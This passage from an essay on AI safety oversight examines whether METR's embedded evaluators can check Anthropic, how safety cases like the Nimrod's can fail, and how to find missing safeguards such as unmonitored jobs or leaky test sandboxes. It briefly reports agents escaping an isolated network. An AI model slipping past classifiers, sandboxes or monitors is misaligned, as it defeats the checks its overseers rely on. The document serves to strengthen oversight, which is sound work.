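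METR also acknowledges that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators after future incidents, and that this affected their judgment during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI for inviting respected researchers but object that the company chose both the investigators and what they saw. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, agrees that the public should not have to rely on companies volunteering for such investigations.

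### Whether embedded evaluators can be a real check

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, who says evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. If a second evaluator can repeat a test, readers don't have to rely entirely on the first evaluator's independence.

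The terms are better than those of the earlier reviews. Сизов (2026) reports in the Ukrainian news article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic has given up its right to block publication. Anthropic can still require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of how it builds its models. METR can publicly criticise those redactions without revealing what was redacted.

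SE Gyges (2026) answers "No" in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* The essay appeared a month before Anthropic published these terms, but most of its objections still apply. METR admits that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

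Gyges also considers METR far too small, with about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, worth about $400,000 in the OpenAI investigation. Gyges traces some of METR's other funding, through a programme at the RAND Corporation, to a charitable funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Anthropic can also end METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor.

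The best reply to Gyges's objection is that someone can correct an honest mistake without a regulator's powers. In July, Anthropic stopped its tests on the day it found the open connection, without being forced to. An evaluator who had found the connection in May and told the right manager could probably have gotten the tests stopped then. The objection is much more serious if the managers already know about a gap and have decided to accept it. Telling them again changes little, and an evaluator whose access depends on those managers has few other options.

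METR has also criticised Anthropic in public. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues found the company's argument about misalignment far from adequate, and in November METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold. An organisation that only wanted to please its host would probably not have published either judgment. But METR accepted Anthropic's overall "low" ratings both times, so these cases don't show what would happen if METR thought the company should stop work.

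Staffing limits METR's ability to rule out missing safeguards more than its ability to find some. Suppose people and agents use Anthropic's models through 200 separate internal systems, and each has a 10% chance of lacking a safeguard. Evaluators who check 20 of them at random have about an 88% chance of finding at least one gap (1 − 0.9²⁰). One gap could be enough to show that the company's general assurance is wrong, but on average the evaluators would find only two of the roughly 20 gaps.

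The reply is weaker on money and access. METR's own account of how its working relationships affected its judgment supports Gyges, even if nobody on its staff was dishonest. The heavy redactions in the November assessment also raise doubts about openness. METR reports that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories announced in October, though the assessment may have fallen under separate terms.

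No rule requires Anthropic to continue the arrangement with METR. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's policy requires an independent review of a risk report only if the model is "highly capable" (a very high bar) and the company considers the report "significantly redacted".

### What a safety case should reveal

A safety case is a structured written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts from a claim, such as "the agent will not delete the customer records", and divides it into smaller claims, each supported by evidence.

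For the small software firm, one of those claims would be that the classifier checks every job the agent runs. To support it, the manager would need a list of the jobs from the system's records and a recent test on each kind. Jobs that staff start from the command line would have no test result, and somebody would have to explain why. Without the document, the manager can say "we have a classifier" and never notice that those test results are missing.

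The list has to come from a source such as access records, not from the authors' memory. Access records would probably have shown the contractor platforms that Anthropic's February risk report left out.

Safety cases can also fail because the people writing them have already decided that the system is safe. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that escaped fuel had probably touched a very hot pipe. The aircraft's design had contained this danger for decades.

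The fleet had a safety case, completed only the year before. BAE Systems wrote most of it for the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for some 30 years. People treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise and missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft.

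The format had nevertheless exposed part of the problem. When BAE presented its work as finished, it had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, so anyone who counted them would have seen that the analysis was incomplete. Some people at BAE knew about the gaps, but BAE did not make them clear to the ministry, and QinetiQ endorsed the work without properly reading BAE's reports. Officials therefore relied on the analysis without knowing that it was incomplete.

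Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that authors would look for dangers instead of collecting support for a conclusion they had already reached. An AI company could similarly ask a separate team to list reasons why each claim might be false. This may not be enough on its own, as the example of the Nimrod's independent adviser suggests, because a reviewer who assumes the authors have been careful may do no better than they did.

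### Asking experts to explain the safeguard

A much easier remedy is to ask someone to explain, step by step, how a safeguard would stop a particular attack. In the experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth, trying to explain how a device worked made people somewhat less sure that they understood it.

These results apply only partly to expert judgments of AI risk, because the researchers measured how well people thought they understood household objects, not how dangerous they considered a product. An engineer might become less sure of how a classifier works and still give the launch the same risk rating. Since the loss of confidence can spread to unrelated things, the exercise could also make people doubt safeguards that work.

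The explanation may be more useful than the change in confidence. When the firm's manager explains what happens after the monitoring raises an alarm, he or she may get no further than "it emails the security inbox" if nobody knows who reads that inbox at night. Similarly, a HubSpot customer who described each step of an automatically triggered agent might realise that the approval screen never appears.

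An explanation is much worse at revealing that a safeguard is off. In June, the staff at Irregular could presumably have explained very well how an isolated test network keeps agents off the internet, but the actual network didn't match the design. The interviewer has to follow "How does it work?" with "Can you show me it working now?", which is a direct test.

### How the remedies compare

The speeds in this table are rough estimates from the cases and examples above.

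| Remedy | Speed | Who can prevent or weaken it | Gaps it is best at finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another company's disclosure | Days after publication, which may come months late | The company that had the incident | Problems nobody had thought to look for |
| Testing before a run | Minutes for a simple check, much longer for rare escapes | The company or its testing contractor | Missing safeguards and known ways around them |
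| Live monitoring | Minutes, if the response works | The company | Escapes in progress, within the runs it covers |
| Visiting investigators | Weeks | The company, through access and scope | Incidents the company has misunderstood |
| Embedded evaluators | Possibly days to warn staff, weeks or longer to publish | The company, by ending access or redacting | Gaps between teams and weak risk arguments |
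| A safety case | Weeks or months | Its authors and reviewers | Claims with no evidence behind them |
| A step-by-step explanation | About an hour | Anyone who declines or skips it | Misunderstood mechanisms and unclear responsibilities |

The people who may hold the false belief also control most of the fastest ways to correct it. A team that is sure its sandbox is closed has little reason to spend a day trying to break it, and if a rule requires a test, the team can choose an easy one. Outsiders have more reason to doubt the sandbox, but they usually arrive later and need permission to inspect it.

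A company could combine the advantages by letting its embedded evaluators choose which safeguards to test, without warning the teams that run those safeguards. Just before each test, the team would write down whether it thought the safeguard was on and what it covered. The evaluators would then try a harmless action that the classifier should block, and learn within minutes whether the team was right. They would need the authority to run the tests and to publish how often teams were wrong, but not how to get past the safeguards. If the company wouldn't agree to that in writing, the evaluators could at least report publicly that it had refused.
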